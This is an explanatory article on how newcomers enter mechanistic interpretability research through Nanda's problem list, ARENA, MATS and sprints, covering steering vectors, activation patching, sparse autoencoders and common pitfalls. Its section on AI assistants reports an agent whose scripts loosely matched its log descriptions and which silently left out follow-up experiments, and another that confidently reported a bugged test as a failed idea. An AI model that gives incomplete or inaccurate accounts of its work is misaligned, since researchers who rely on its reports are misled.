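# Problem lists, curricula and fellowships as routes into interpretability research

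## What is interpretability research, and what are the routes into it?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's general design, and an automatic training process then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so it comes with no explanation of how it works. Neel Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) that programs like GPT-3 can produce fluent English, but nobody knows how to write such a program in ordinary code.

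Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal computations, and not only its inputs and outputs. Researchers disagree about how much more the term should imply. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, interpret it strictly, as aiming to specify a network's computation completely, if possible as explicitly as pseudocode. That aim has since become less popular. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with a direct bearing on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar move at Anthropic, towards work likely to matter within 6 to 18 months. This change matters to beginners because much of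 the introductory material dates from the years when full reverse engineering was the goal.

Since about 2022, people with no background in interpretability research have had several routes into it besides a doctorate: published lists of open problems, coding courses, weekend hackathons and mentored fellowships. Most of these routes assume some knowledge of the transformer, a kind of neural network, and of a few techniques for looking inside it.

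### What goes on inside a transformer

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how a transformer does this in a way that makes the later techniques easy to describe.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that beginners often practise on, the list has 768 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and every position in the text has its own.

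A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes attention weights for that position and all earlier ones, uses them to take a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The second part, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. The numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt are its activations, which change with every prompt, unlike the learned weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

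At the end the model multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Since every part of the model has only ever added to the stream, the final vector is a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum (\text{attention head outputs}) + \sum (\text{feed-forward outputs})$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each term and adding up afterwards. So each head and each feed-forward block has its own measurable share in every logit. (Transformers also rescale the vector before they compute the logits, which spoils the arithmetic slightly. The usual remedy is to treat the scaling factor as a constant.)

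### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce an identifiable behaviour. The standard first example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and some sentences later reaches "Ada" again. A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" contains information about "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, puts most of its attention weight on positions where this copied information matches the current token. It therefore attends to "Lovelace" and raises the logit for "Lovelace" as the next token. Researchers first worked this out in models with two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and Nanda wrote in 2022 that induction heads seemed to recur in every model anyone had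 studied.

An explanation of this kind identifies the parts and what each one does, so it also predicts what should happen when someone interferes with them. Testing those predictions can mislead, as it can with another well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which handles indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary". *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that if a researcher deletes a certain important head in this circuit, a later head takes over much of its job. Someone who tested the head only by deleting it would conclude that it hardly mattered.

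### The techniques beginners learn first

*Direct logit attribution* uses the sum above. The researcher multiplies the output of one head or feed-forward block by the final matrix to see how far that component pushed the model towards a given token. The method captures only direct effects, so a head that matters because a later head uses its output will score close to zero.

*Activation patching* detects those indirect effects. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the first could be the sentence about Mary and John, and the second a version in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then copies a single activation from the first run into the second. If the prediction shifts from "John" towards "Mary", that activation carried information about who should get the drink.

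A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, essentially one weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A *steering vector* helps test whether it does. In one common method, researchers take the average activation over a few dozen cheerful prompts, subtract the average over a few dozen sad ones, and add the difference to the residual stream while the model writes. If the text becomes more cheerful, the direction has a causal effect.

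Studying *maximum activating examples* requires the least mathematics. The researcher runs a large body of text through the model, keeps the passages on which a neuron responds most strongly, and reads them for a common theme. Any theme is a hypothesis that still needs testing on new inputs. Nanda built a website, Neuroscope, that displays such passages for the neurons of several language models.

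Reading neurons this way is difficult because some of them respond to things with no evident connection. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. Researchers try to undo this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from only a few directions in a large dictionary. They hope each direction will stand for one concept.

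That rationale is now in dispute. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examined the image model that had supplied much of the original evidence and blamed its confusing neurons on architectural problems and weak tools. Cammarata found that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Nanda disputes the essay's conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Newcomers who learn to use sparse autoencoders are therefore learning a tool whose original rationale specialists still disputed in October 2026.

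### A question, skills, a deadline or a mentor

The routes into interpretability research differ mainly in what they provide. A problem list provides published research questions, written so that outsiders can pick one and start, and it is open to anyone.

Courses teach the skills needed for interpretability research. Opinions differ on how much a beginner needs to know. In an early guide, Nanda and Smith gave a fairly short list: linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, and a thorough grasp of the transformer. They thought most people wildly overestimate the requirements. The best-known course is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a London bootcamp that also supports people who study its materials on their own.

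A research sprint mostly adds a deadline. One person or a small team tries to get a result and write it up within a fixed period, from a weekend to a few weeks. Hackathons are the shortest kind, and they have also reached ordinary university teaching. One computer science course at Calvin University points students to the Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon and Nanda's problem list.

Fellowships provide a mentor, the scarcest of the four, so they accept only some applicants. MATS, the fellowship that appears most often in the record, pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced researchers for about three months. Interpretability is only one of its subjects.

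People often combine these routes. ARENA ends with a week-long project, and MATS has used a sprint inside its own programme. ARENA counts alumni who became MATS scholars among its successes, and MATS will naturally count them too, so adding up the programmes' claims would count some people twice.

### From 2021 to 2026

MATS began as a trial programme in alignment theory, by which the organisers meant reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran the six-week trial in late 2021, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. Participants worked ten hours a week and finished by rewriting and expanding an existing piece of research. MATS now has interpretability fellows, whose work is more hands-on.

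The first of the coding bootcamps came a few weeks later. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure invited applications for three weeks of training, from 3 to 22 January 2022. They expected about 20 participants, but Redwood later reported 28. MLAB taught machine-learning skills for alignment research in general. Redwood planned a second run for about 40 people in August 2022 and has since said that it has no plans for another.

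That same summer MATS held its first full-scale programme, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors. It ran for five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. The call for the next cohort, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, listed 17 mentors, now including Nanda. Applicants applied to a stream (the group working under a particular mentor or team) and answered that stream's selection questions. In December 2022 Nanda published his problem list, which graded each problem by difficulty.

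ARENA roughly continued MLAB's work after MLAB stopped. Its second run opened in London on 22 May 2023, in the same offices as MATS. ARENA described the course as comparable to MLAB but longer, at six weeks, with nine days on transformers and interpretability.

By 2024 the problem list was showing its age. On 18 July Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with its own interpretability team, published *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas*, partly because many of Nanda's problems no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier. Nanda added a note to the old list the next day, saying that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems and that it did not cover sparse autoencoders at all. (They had become one of the busier topics in the meantime.)

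The next big collection, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), has more than two dozen authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere. It first appeared in January 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in September. It surveys what the field has yet to work out, so a beginner looking for a two-week project has to do more to narrow a problem down than with either of the earlier lists.

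The courses and fellowships were still being offered in 2026. ARENA had 26 in-person participants for its eighth run, in May and June, and planned to take about 30 for a ninth between 5 October and 6 November. MATS scheduled the main phase of its autumn programme for 28 September to 4 December. LASR Labs, another full-time research programme, recruited for a summer cohort in the London building where ARENA also runs.

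### Neel Nanda's part in all this

Nanda contributed to most of these routes. He wrote the 2022 list and TransformerLens, the code library it recommends for experiments, and co-authored the 2025 review. ARENA credits his work in the description of its interpretability material. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Neel Nanda*, he has worked with about 60 MATS scholars. Another MATS version of the profile dates his growing pessimism about ambitious mechanistic interpretability to mid-2024.

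Much of what is known about how beginners fare in this field comes from him. His account deserves attention because few people can have watched more beginners closely. But his reports of how quickly newcomers progress in his stream are about his own programme and people he selected for it. He is open about having a stake, and in the 2022 list he calls his opinion of the field "highly biased".

Testimony from people with no connection to Nanda is harder to find than the number of organisations suggests. Apollo Research wrote that lists like his had been very useful to people breaking into the field, but didn't say who they were or how many. The acknowledgements in Nanda's list include Lee Sharkey, who contributed to Apollo's list, and Callum McDougall, who handled applications for ARENA's 2023 course and later co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* with Nanda.

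## Why can a newcomer get an interpretability result within days?

Newcomers can get a result within days largely because of the kind of experiment that beginners do. For example, in September 2025 Nanda suggested that people new to the field build a "happiness" steering vector for GPT-2 Small. Someone who already programs in Python can probably do this in an afternoon, though finding out whether the result means anything takes longer.

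### Building the happiness vector

The beginner starts with 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, which another language model can write. A happy prompt might be "I got the job and I can't stop smiling", and a sad one "The dog died on Tuesday and the house is very quiet". A short program runs all 64 through GPT-2 Small and records the residual stream after a middle layer, say the sixth, which gives 768 numbers for every token. The program averages them over each set of prompts, leaving out each prompt's first token, where activations are often abnormally large for reasons unrelated to the text. It then subtracts one average from the other:

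$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{happy}} - \bar{a}_{\text{sad}}$$

Both sets contain short English sentences about everyday life. Whatever the model computes about those shared properties appears in both averages and cancels out, so $v$ should mostly reflect the difference in mood.

Next the beginner gives the model a neutral opening, such as "This morning I went to the", and lets it write. At every step the program changes the activation $h$ at the chosen layer to

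$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength of the push.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an activation had two entries instead of 768, and each set had two prompts. The happy prompts give (4, 1) and (2, 1), which average to (3, 1). The sad ones give (1, 3) and (1, 1), which average to (1, 2). So $v$ = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). If the neutral opening produces $h$ = (1, 4), then $\alpha$ = 1 turns it into (3, 3). With $\alpha$ = 20 it becomes (41, −16), which is nothing like the activations the later layers handled in training, and the model would probably produce repetition or nonsense.

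Finally, a stronger language model rates how happy the continuations are. If the steered ones score higher than the unsteered ones, the beginner has a result.

### Four checks

At this point the result is only a demonstration. Any push of that size might have changed the ratings, or the beginner might have tried many values of $\alpha$ and got lucky with one. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had to rule out similar explanations in *SAEScientist-Bench*, when they tested how well AI agents find steering directions, and their method is a good one for a beginner to copy.

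The first check uses a random vector of the same length as $v$. In the invented example, $v$ has length √5, and (−1, −2) would work as a control because it has the same length and is at right angles to $v$. In 768 dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to $v$, so the control disturbs the model just as much but has almost nothing to do with mood. Several random vectors are better than one, because a single result could be a fluke.

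The test prompts should also be new. A beginner who tries ten values of $\alpha$ on twenty prompts and reports the best score on those same prompts is partly reporting luck. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ on five separate prompts before they ran the final test. If the happy prompts used to compute $v$ were mostly about weddings and the sad ones about hospitals, $v$ may represent weddings rather than happiness, and a judge will probably rate weddings as happy. Pairing the original prompts by topic (a good wedding with a bad wedding) addresses this problem better than using new test prompts.

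Trying several values of $\alpha$ tests whether the effect behaves as expected. The text should get happier as $\alpha$ increases over some range, and sadder when $\alpha$ is negative. If a vector works at only one strength, the result is suspect.

The last check is to score coherence separately, because a judge may well rate a continuation that reads "happy happy happy" as very happy. In one of Tan and colleagues' tasks, on property listings, an agent preferred a direction that steered the text more strongly, and the share of degenerate outputs rose from 32.5 to 52.5 per cent.

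Their steering score puts the control into a formula. A judge rates each text from 0 to 4 for how strongly it expresses the target, and the score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{v} - \max(T_{\text{unsteered}},\ T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

where each $T$ is an average rating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unsteered text averages 1.5 for happiness, randomly steered text 1.9 and text steered with $v$ 2.9. The score is 100 × (2.9 − 1.9) / 4 = 25. Someone who had compared only with unsteered text would have reported 35, and the extra ten points would have come from pushing the model at all.

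### Why the experiment is quick

The exercise doesn't require training a model, which is the slow and expensive part of most machine-learning research. Anyone can download GPT-2 Small, and it is tiny by current standards, so 64 short prompts take seconds on modest hardware. The experimenter can also read or overwrite any number inside it and repeat a run exactly, which nobody studying a brain can do. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field "a dream problem for research agents" because its experiments run entirely on a computer and its findings allow causal tests, properties that suit human beginners just as well.

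Ready-made libraries save most of the remaining labour. TransformerLens lets a program fetch or replace a named activation in a few lines of code. A respectable analysis may need only a few tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent built to explain the parts of known circuits with four TransformerLens tools, including activation patching and a tool that just lists the tokens in a prompt. The agent used about 14 tool calls to explain each component.

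Beginners can also use sparse autoencoders that other people have already trained. Training them for a modern language model takes a lot of computing power, but Google has published a collection called Gemma Scope for its Gemma models. The dictionary that Tan and colleagues used has 131,072 directions to look through for a single layer.

Because these experiments need so few resources, research can move very fast. Nanda thinks a beginner who is exploring should aim for a new plot every few minutes and change approach after two hours of learning nothing. He also thinks that before running an experiment that will take more than half an hour, they should ask whether they could learn as much from a faster one.

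The question has to be small too. A newcomer can answer "Does this vector make GPT-2 Small more cheerful?" in a weekend because it concerns one direction at one layer of one model, but "How does GPT-2 Small represent emotion?" would take longer. Many worthwhile interpretability questions are hard to narrow this way. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), an account of a MATS project on sparse autoencoders, reports that properly testing one design change on real language models easily costs more than $1,000. Nanda accordingly steers beginners away from projects that need a lot of computing.

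### Fast skills first

Nanda's advice on how to learn research follows from the same fact. People learn by trying things and finding out whether they worked, so they learn fastest where the answer comes back soonest. He sorts the skills of a researcher roughly like this:

| Feedback arrives in | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting one result |
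| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project; recognising a bad idea before spending time on it |
| Months | Having good research ideas |

A beginner might interpret a few hundred plots in a month but see the outcome of at most one or two research ideas. Nanda concludes that beginners should practise the skills near the top of the table and, for now, rely on others for those near the bottom. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he recommends using a mentor's judgement for the first project or two, or replicating a published paper and extending it. He also compares a mentor's judgements to training data, because the beginner can predict what the mentor will say and then check how far off the prediction was.

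Choosing a problem is only part of what researchers mean by research taste, however. Nanda also includes noticing which odd result deserves a second look, designing an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations, and identifying which claim the evidence supports. A beginner has to make those choices during the project, even if someone else chose the topic.

Nanda's plan has three stages. The first is learning the basics, which he caps at a month of full-time work, or around 200 hours. The beginner writes a small transformer from scratch, learns the main techniques well enough to code them, and skims the literature. The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway mini-projects, each lasting one to five days. The beginner doesn't need to write these up, but Nanda wants them to spend at least an hour afterwards reviewing what went wrong. In the third stage, the beginner works in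 sprints of one or two weeks and decides at the end of each whether to continue. The default is to drop the project and start another, so only projects that are going really well grow into full-length research.

So "within days" usually means days after some weeks of preparation. Some people skip the preparation, and Nanda says many applicants to his MATS stream who are new to the subject spend a weekend on a small project. The 200-hour figure is also for people who already know basic Python and some machine learning.

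The mini-projects cover only the work between choosing a good idea and writing up the result. Nanda divides this work into exploration, when the researcher doesn't yet know what to ask, and understanding, when the researcher has a definite hypothesis to test. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are already at the understanding stage. They don't yet have the plan they feel they should have, and they need to look at more data.

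This is a sensible argument, but it rests on one supervisor's experience. Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he set out his view of the research process, and he says it may not suit everyone. Nobody seems to have compared beginners taught this way with beginners who read for six months first. In his own list of skills, Nanda also classes interpreting a single result as fast to learn, but spotting the subtle cases where a result doesn't support the claim as slow. A newcomer following the plan will therefore produce results for some time before being able to tell which are wrong.

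### How quick results go wrong

Cherry-picking is the easiest mistake to make, and researchers often do it without meaning to deceive. For example, a steered model might write twenty continuations, of which three are cheerful, and only those three go into the write-up. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance how many continuations to show and drawing them at random.

The same thing happens when researchers name a direction or a neuron after the texts that activate it most. In one of Tan and colleagues' tasks, an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, searched for a direction that represented cats. It found a candidate with an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about cats. The agent then tested "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.54. The direction was detecting the letters c-a-t, which sentences about pets alone would not have revealed.

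A missing baseline can make a true result look much more important than it is. In the happiness exercise, the obvious baseline is to put a cheerful sentence at the start of the prompt. If that works just as well, the direction still has a causal effect on the text, but the vector is no great advance in controlling models. Nanda tells researchers to actively look for strong baselines and warns that "beautiful methods" often perform worse than simple ones.

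The most tempting error is to accept an explanation because it fits the data, without intervening to test it. In Tan and colleagues' work, one agent submitted a direction for Portuguese text that separated Portuguese from other text better than chance, but pushing the model along that direction produced no Portuguese.

Published claims have failed in similar ways. In a 2024 paper on how circuits develop during training, Tigges and colleagues described one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues' agent examined the same head and did not find that pattern consistently. The researchers then checked the head on 150 passages from a large general collection of text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. That is far more than chance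 would produce in a passage of any length, but too low for the label to be accurate as a general description of the head. The label may still be accurate for the narrow set of sentences in the original circuit, which are about people giving things to each other. The mistake, a small one, was to apply a label that fitted some inputs to the head's behaviour on all of them. A beginner who studies a component on twenty similar prompts risks making the same mistake.

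Nanda advises beginners to treat every result as false until they have tried and failed to disprove it, and to be most suspicious of exciting results. He suggests spending five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be wrong before testing it. He has also said he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

### What AI assistants have changed

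Writing and debugging code used to take up much of a beginner's time, and language models now do a large part of it. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that the models were "quite bad" at expert-level work but pretty good at junior-level work, which made them very useful for getting into a new field. He also thought his MATS fellows had become strikingly better over about six months, and he credited much of that to better models. This is only his impression, and he may have been getting better at choosing fellows.

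By early 2026, experienced researchers were describing a bigger change. Willison (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing by building a quick version himself or asking a student to. He now gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which produces a first answer using a few days of computing time and almost no human effort.

For a beginner, this probably means that the happiness exercise with all four checks now takes no longer than the bare demonstration once did. An agent can write the control conditions, run them at every layer and plot the results while the beginner does something else. More ambitious weekend projects are also possible, but they can fail. One hobbyist asked Claude Opus 4.6 to investigate whether soft prompts (learned vectors that stand in for a written prompt) can be broken down into ordinary written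 ones. The session ran for about 36 hours, with the hobbyist present for only a couple of them, and produced a huge amount of material. Most of what the hobbyist spot-checked looked fine, but some scripts only loosely matched their descriptions in the agent's log, and the agent had left out obvious follow-up experiments without mentioning it. The hobbyist abandoned the write-up after concluding that they lacked the skills to judge the work.

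The MATS project on sparse autoencoders went better. The researcher had a benchmark built from artificial data in which the roughly 16,000 true features are known, so each new design got an objective score in about 20 minutes. The score, called F1, measures how accurately the autoencoder detects those features, with a maximum of 1. The best existing design scored 0.88. Claude worked alone overnight, repeatedly inventing an idea, testing it and writing a report, and reached 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human suggestions, it reached 0.97, as good as a probe trained on the right answers. One improvement came from a 2010 paper the researcher had never heard of.

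Claude also made a beginner's mistake when a bug meant that one sprint tested nothing and it confidently reported that the idea had failed. The researcher noticed and had it run the sprint again. Readers raised a more general worry in the comments, that an agent that tries hundreds of variations will find some that score well by chance. The researcher agreed that this probably explained some of the gains, and at the time of writing had not been able to show that the new design helped on real language models. The researcher had also helped create the benchmark and had a collection of earlier experiments for Claude to draw on, so the project is better evidence of what an expert can do with an agent than of what a newcomer can.

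Agents can largely do the starter projects without a human. Haklay and colleagues' agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, explained the components of six published circuits well enough to look roughly competitive with human experts. But when the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. The agent also used its experimental results, since its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers scrambled most of them. Still, because Claude can recall published findings, a famous circuit is now a poor test of whether an agent, or a beginner relying on one, can do research.

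Tan and colleagues' benchmark is harder to pass from memory and is close in spirit to the happiness exercise. Ten agents each looked for directions in Gemma-2-9B that represented 20 concepts, and the evaluation compared their choices with directions that experts had picked:

| Measure | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the concept apart from other text | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.47 | 57.75 |
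| Overall | 65.82 | 85.56 |

The agents designed good experiments but sometimes misread the results. Claude Opus 5, which had caught the copycat problem, submitted a "Portuguese" direction even though, in its own test, the direction responded more strongly to English (4.50) than to Portuguese (3.81). Another agent dismissed a very strong response as negligible, when that response should have ruled out its answer.

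No beginners took the test, so it doesn't show how agents compare with them. The gap between agents and experts is also likely to shrink, because the agents' scores rose closely with their general ability and AI companies have released stronger models since September 2026. Access to a model's internals may not be what agents need most. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that current tools for reading activations give interpretability agents no clear gains.

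Chenhao Tan argued in November 2025 that the bottleneck had moved from getting AI agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes AI evaluators that he and his collaborators have since built to do this reviewing. They examine the code and data behind an interpretability paper to check whether the work followed its plan, whether the results come out the same when rerun, and whether they extend to new cases. Nanda advises beginners to write the code themselves when learning a new library, and to reimplement the key experiments by hand before publishing anything an AI mostly wrote.

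## How do published problem lists give newcomers a project?

Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mainly for newcomers who don't yet have research questions of their own. It consists of a guide to getting started, an introduction and nine posts, each on a different research area.

In each post, Nanda first explains why the area matters, usually through a paper he wants people to build on, then gives advice and resources, including code to copy, and finally lists the problems. Some of the advice could keep a beginner from wasting a day. For example, removing the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small ruins the model's performance in general, so a beginner who finds that this block "matters" for some task has probably learned nothing about the task.

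Nanda gave every problem a difficulty rating from A to D and starred the ones that most excited him. He called the ratings, and especially the time estimates, very rough guesses.

| Rating | Nanda's estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation | How does a small transformer find the larger or smaller of two whole numbers? |
| B | At least several weeks, though partial progress should come sooner | How does a language model choose the right pronoun? |
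| C | Possibly a two- to three-month internship | How does a language model add two-digit numbers? |
| D | No estimate, because the project still needs planning | Explore the lottery ticket hypothesis |

### What makes a problem easy to start

For the A problem, the beginner trains a tiny transformer on examples such as "17, 42 → 42" and then works out how it picks the larger number. An obvious first guess is that an attention head gives more weight to the larger number and copies it to the output. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, there are only 10,000 pairs, so the beginner can check the guess on all of them. The beginner also has an analysis to imitate, because Nanda had already worked out how a one-layer transformer did modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, and published the code.

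So the beginner knows which model to study, has a method to copy and can tell when the work is finished. Another A-rated problem is even more specific. Redwood Research had worked out the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, and a Stanford group had trained five copies of that model from different random starting points. Nanda asks whether the same circuit appears in the copies, and says a beginner should be able to reuse Redwood's code almost exactly.

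The pronoun problem leaves more for the beginner to decide. After "Lina is a great friend, isn't", a model should continue with "she". The beginner can measure how far the logit for "she" exceeds the logit for "he", then patch in activations from a sentence about a man and see which attention heads change the difference. Nanda recommends tasks of this form because the answer is a single token, there is one natural wrong answer to compare it with, and the pattern is common in training text. But nobody knows in advance how many heads are involved, or how much of the computation happens in the feed-forward blocks, which are harder to interpret.

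Two-digit addition needs a bigger model. Nanda reported that GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, got 15 per cent of these sums right and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, got 50 per cent, and that smaller models were inadequate. He advised against using models this large for a first project because they are slow, messy and expensive to run.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is the idea that a large untrained network already contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well by itself, if it kept its original starting weights. An instruction to "explore" this idea gives a beginner no model, no method and no way of knowing when to stop. A narrower version elsewhere on the list, rated B, is to take a toy model that learns induction heads and test whether changing its starting weights can prevent the heads from forming. This gives the beginner a circuit to look for and an experiment to run.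 The difficulty rating therefore depends heavily on how much planning Nanda had already done.

### Trackers for claiming problems

When many people work from one list, several may pick the same problem without knowing it. Jay Bailey put Nanda's problems into a public table, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. One column lists finished work, and another lists people who are working on a problem or want to. To be listed, people leave a comment with the date and often an email address, and Bailey adds it to the table. The date matters because a recent claim should deter a newcomer more than an old one.

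A reader called Kunvar later built a version in Coda, an online document tool. The Coda table has filters for difficulty and a column for people who want collaborators or a mentor. (Its title is "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", which is also the title of the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, but the two are unrelated.) A count of its rows gives this:

| Area | A | B | C | D |
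|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Algorithmic problems | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Superposition | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Training dynamics | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| Techniques and tools | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 |
| Image models | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Learned features | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **64** | **169** | **91** | **15** |

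That makes 339 problems, well over the 200 in the title, partly because variants of one question have separate rows. The counts are also a little rough because Nanda gave some problems a difficulty range, such as B to C, and the Coda table lists only one letter for each, sometimes the easier and sometimes the harder.

Half the problems are rated B, so the typical entry is a project of several weeks. Someone interested in image models or reinforcement learning had no A problem to start with. The learned-features area has by far the most A problems, but many of them consist of browsing Neuroscope for a neuron that responds to, say, Python code or words with two meanings. Anyone can start such a search in minutes, though it has no obvious end because there is always another neuron to look at.

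### What a blank cell means

*Card View for COP*, a second view of the Coda table, shows existing work on 13 of the 339 problems: seven As, four Bs, two Cs and no Ds. That is 11 per cent of the A problems and about 2 per cent of the Bs and Cs. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the list led to very little work, mostly on the easier problems.

The low total mostly reflects gaps in record-keeping. A cell stays empty unless someone notices a result, connects it with the list and leaves a comment, and the last dated entry in the Coda table is from April 2024. Bailey's spreadsheet, which stayed in use longer, lists existing work on about 18 of the first 98 problems, while the Coda table lists it for 9. Two-digit addition, for example, has a link in the spreadsheet but a blank in Coda.

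A filled cell doesn't mean a problem is solved, either. Under two-digit addition, the spreadsheet links to a page with the claim that "Transformer addition is now explained" and to two posts on subtraction. All three concern small models trained only to do arithmetic, whereas Nanda had asked about real language models. Other entries are worded more cautiously. For example, one links to a paper that "may tackle the problem", and another to a student project that its contributor believes is a partial solution.

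The claims are more informative about who used the list. One person wanted a topic for a bachelor's thesis. Another took on the problem of how models close brackets as a project for a course run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety. The partial solution on modular subtraction appears to be a final project for a computer science course at Yale. These people seem to be the kind of readers Nanda had in mind, and nothing in the entries suggests that they knew him.

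Many people who claimed a problem probably never finished it. The Coda table has claims on 12 problems, five of them by Kunvar, and nine of the 12 show no existing work. Some of those people may have finished without reporting it, but a public claim is easy to make and to abandon. People kept claiming problems after Nanda disowned the list in July 2024. Someone claimed five-digit addition in April 2025, next to the link that describes addition as explained, and another person claimed a problem on toy language models that May.

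### From the list to a paper

The question of how real language models do two-digit addition now has a detailed answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J and two other models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right with their prompts, far more than the 15 per cent quoted by Nanda, who had warned that the format of the question might matter.

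They found that the models represent a number partly as a set of positions on circles, like the hands of several clocks. On a clock with a period of 10, the number 27 sits seven tenths of the way round and 58 sits eight tenths of the way round. Adding the two turns gives fifteen tenths, which is the same position as five tenths, so the answer ends in 5. A clock with a period of 100 puts the numbers at 27 and 58 hundredths of a turn, which add up to 85 hundredths. The models use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line that gives the number's overall size. For a number $a$, that makes nine quantities:

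$$a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The researchers call the whole pattern a helix because it combines a circle with a line. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the final position. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn this helix into logits.

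To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the activation at that position with a version of the original number's activation rebuilt from the nine quantities alone. At the best layer, this raised the logit for the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the complete original activation and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional statistical summary. The helix captures most of what addition needs. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so numbers probably have structure that it misses. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

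Nanda had come remarkably close to predicting this. His hint for the problem was to look for directions in the residual stream corresponding to

$$\cos((a+b+x)\,\omega) \quad \text{and} \quad \sin((a+b+x)\,\omega), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi k}{100}$$

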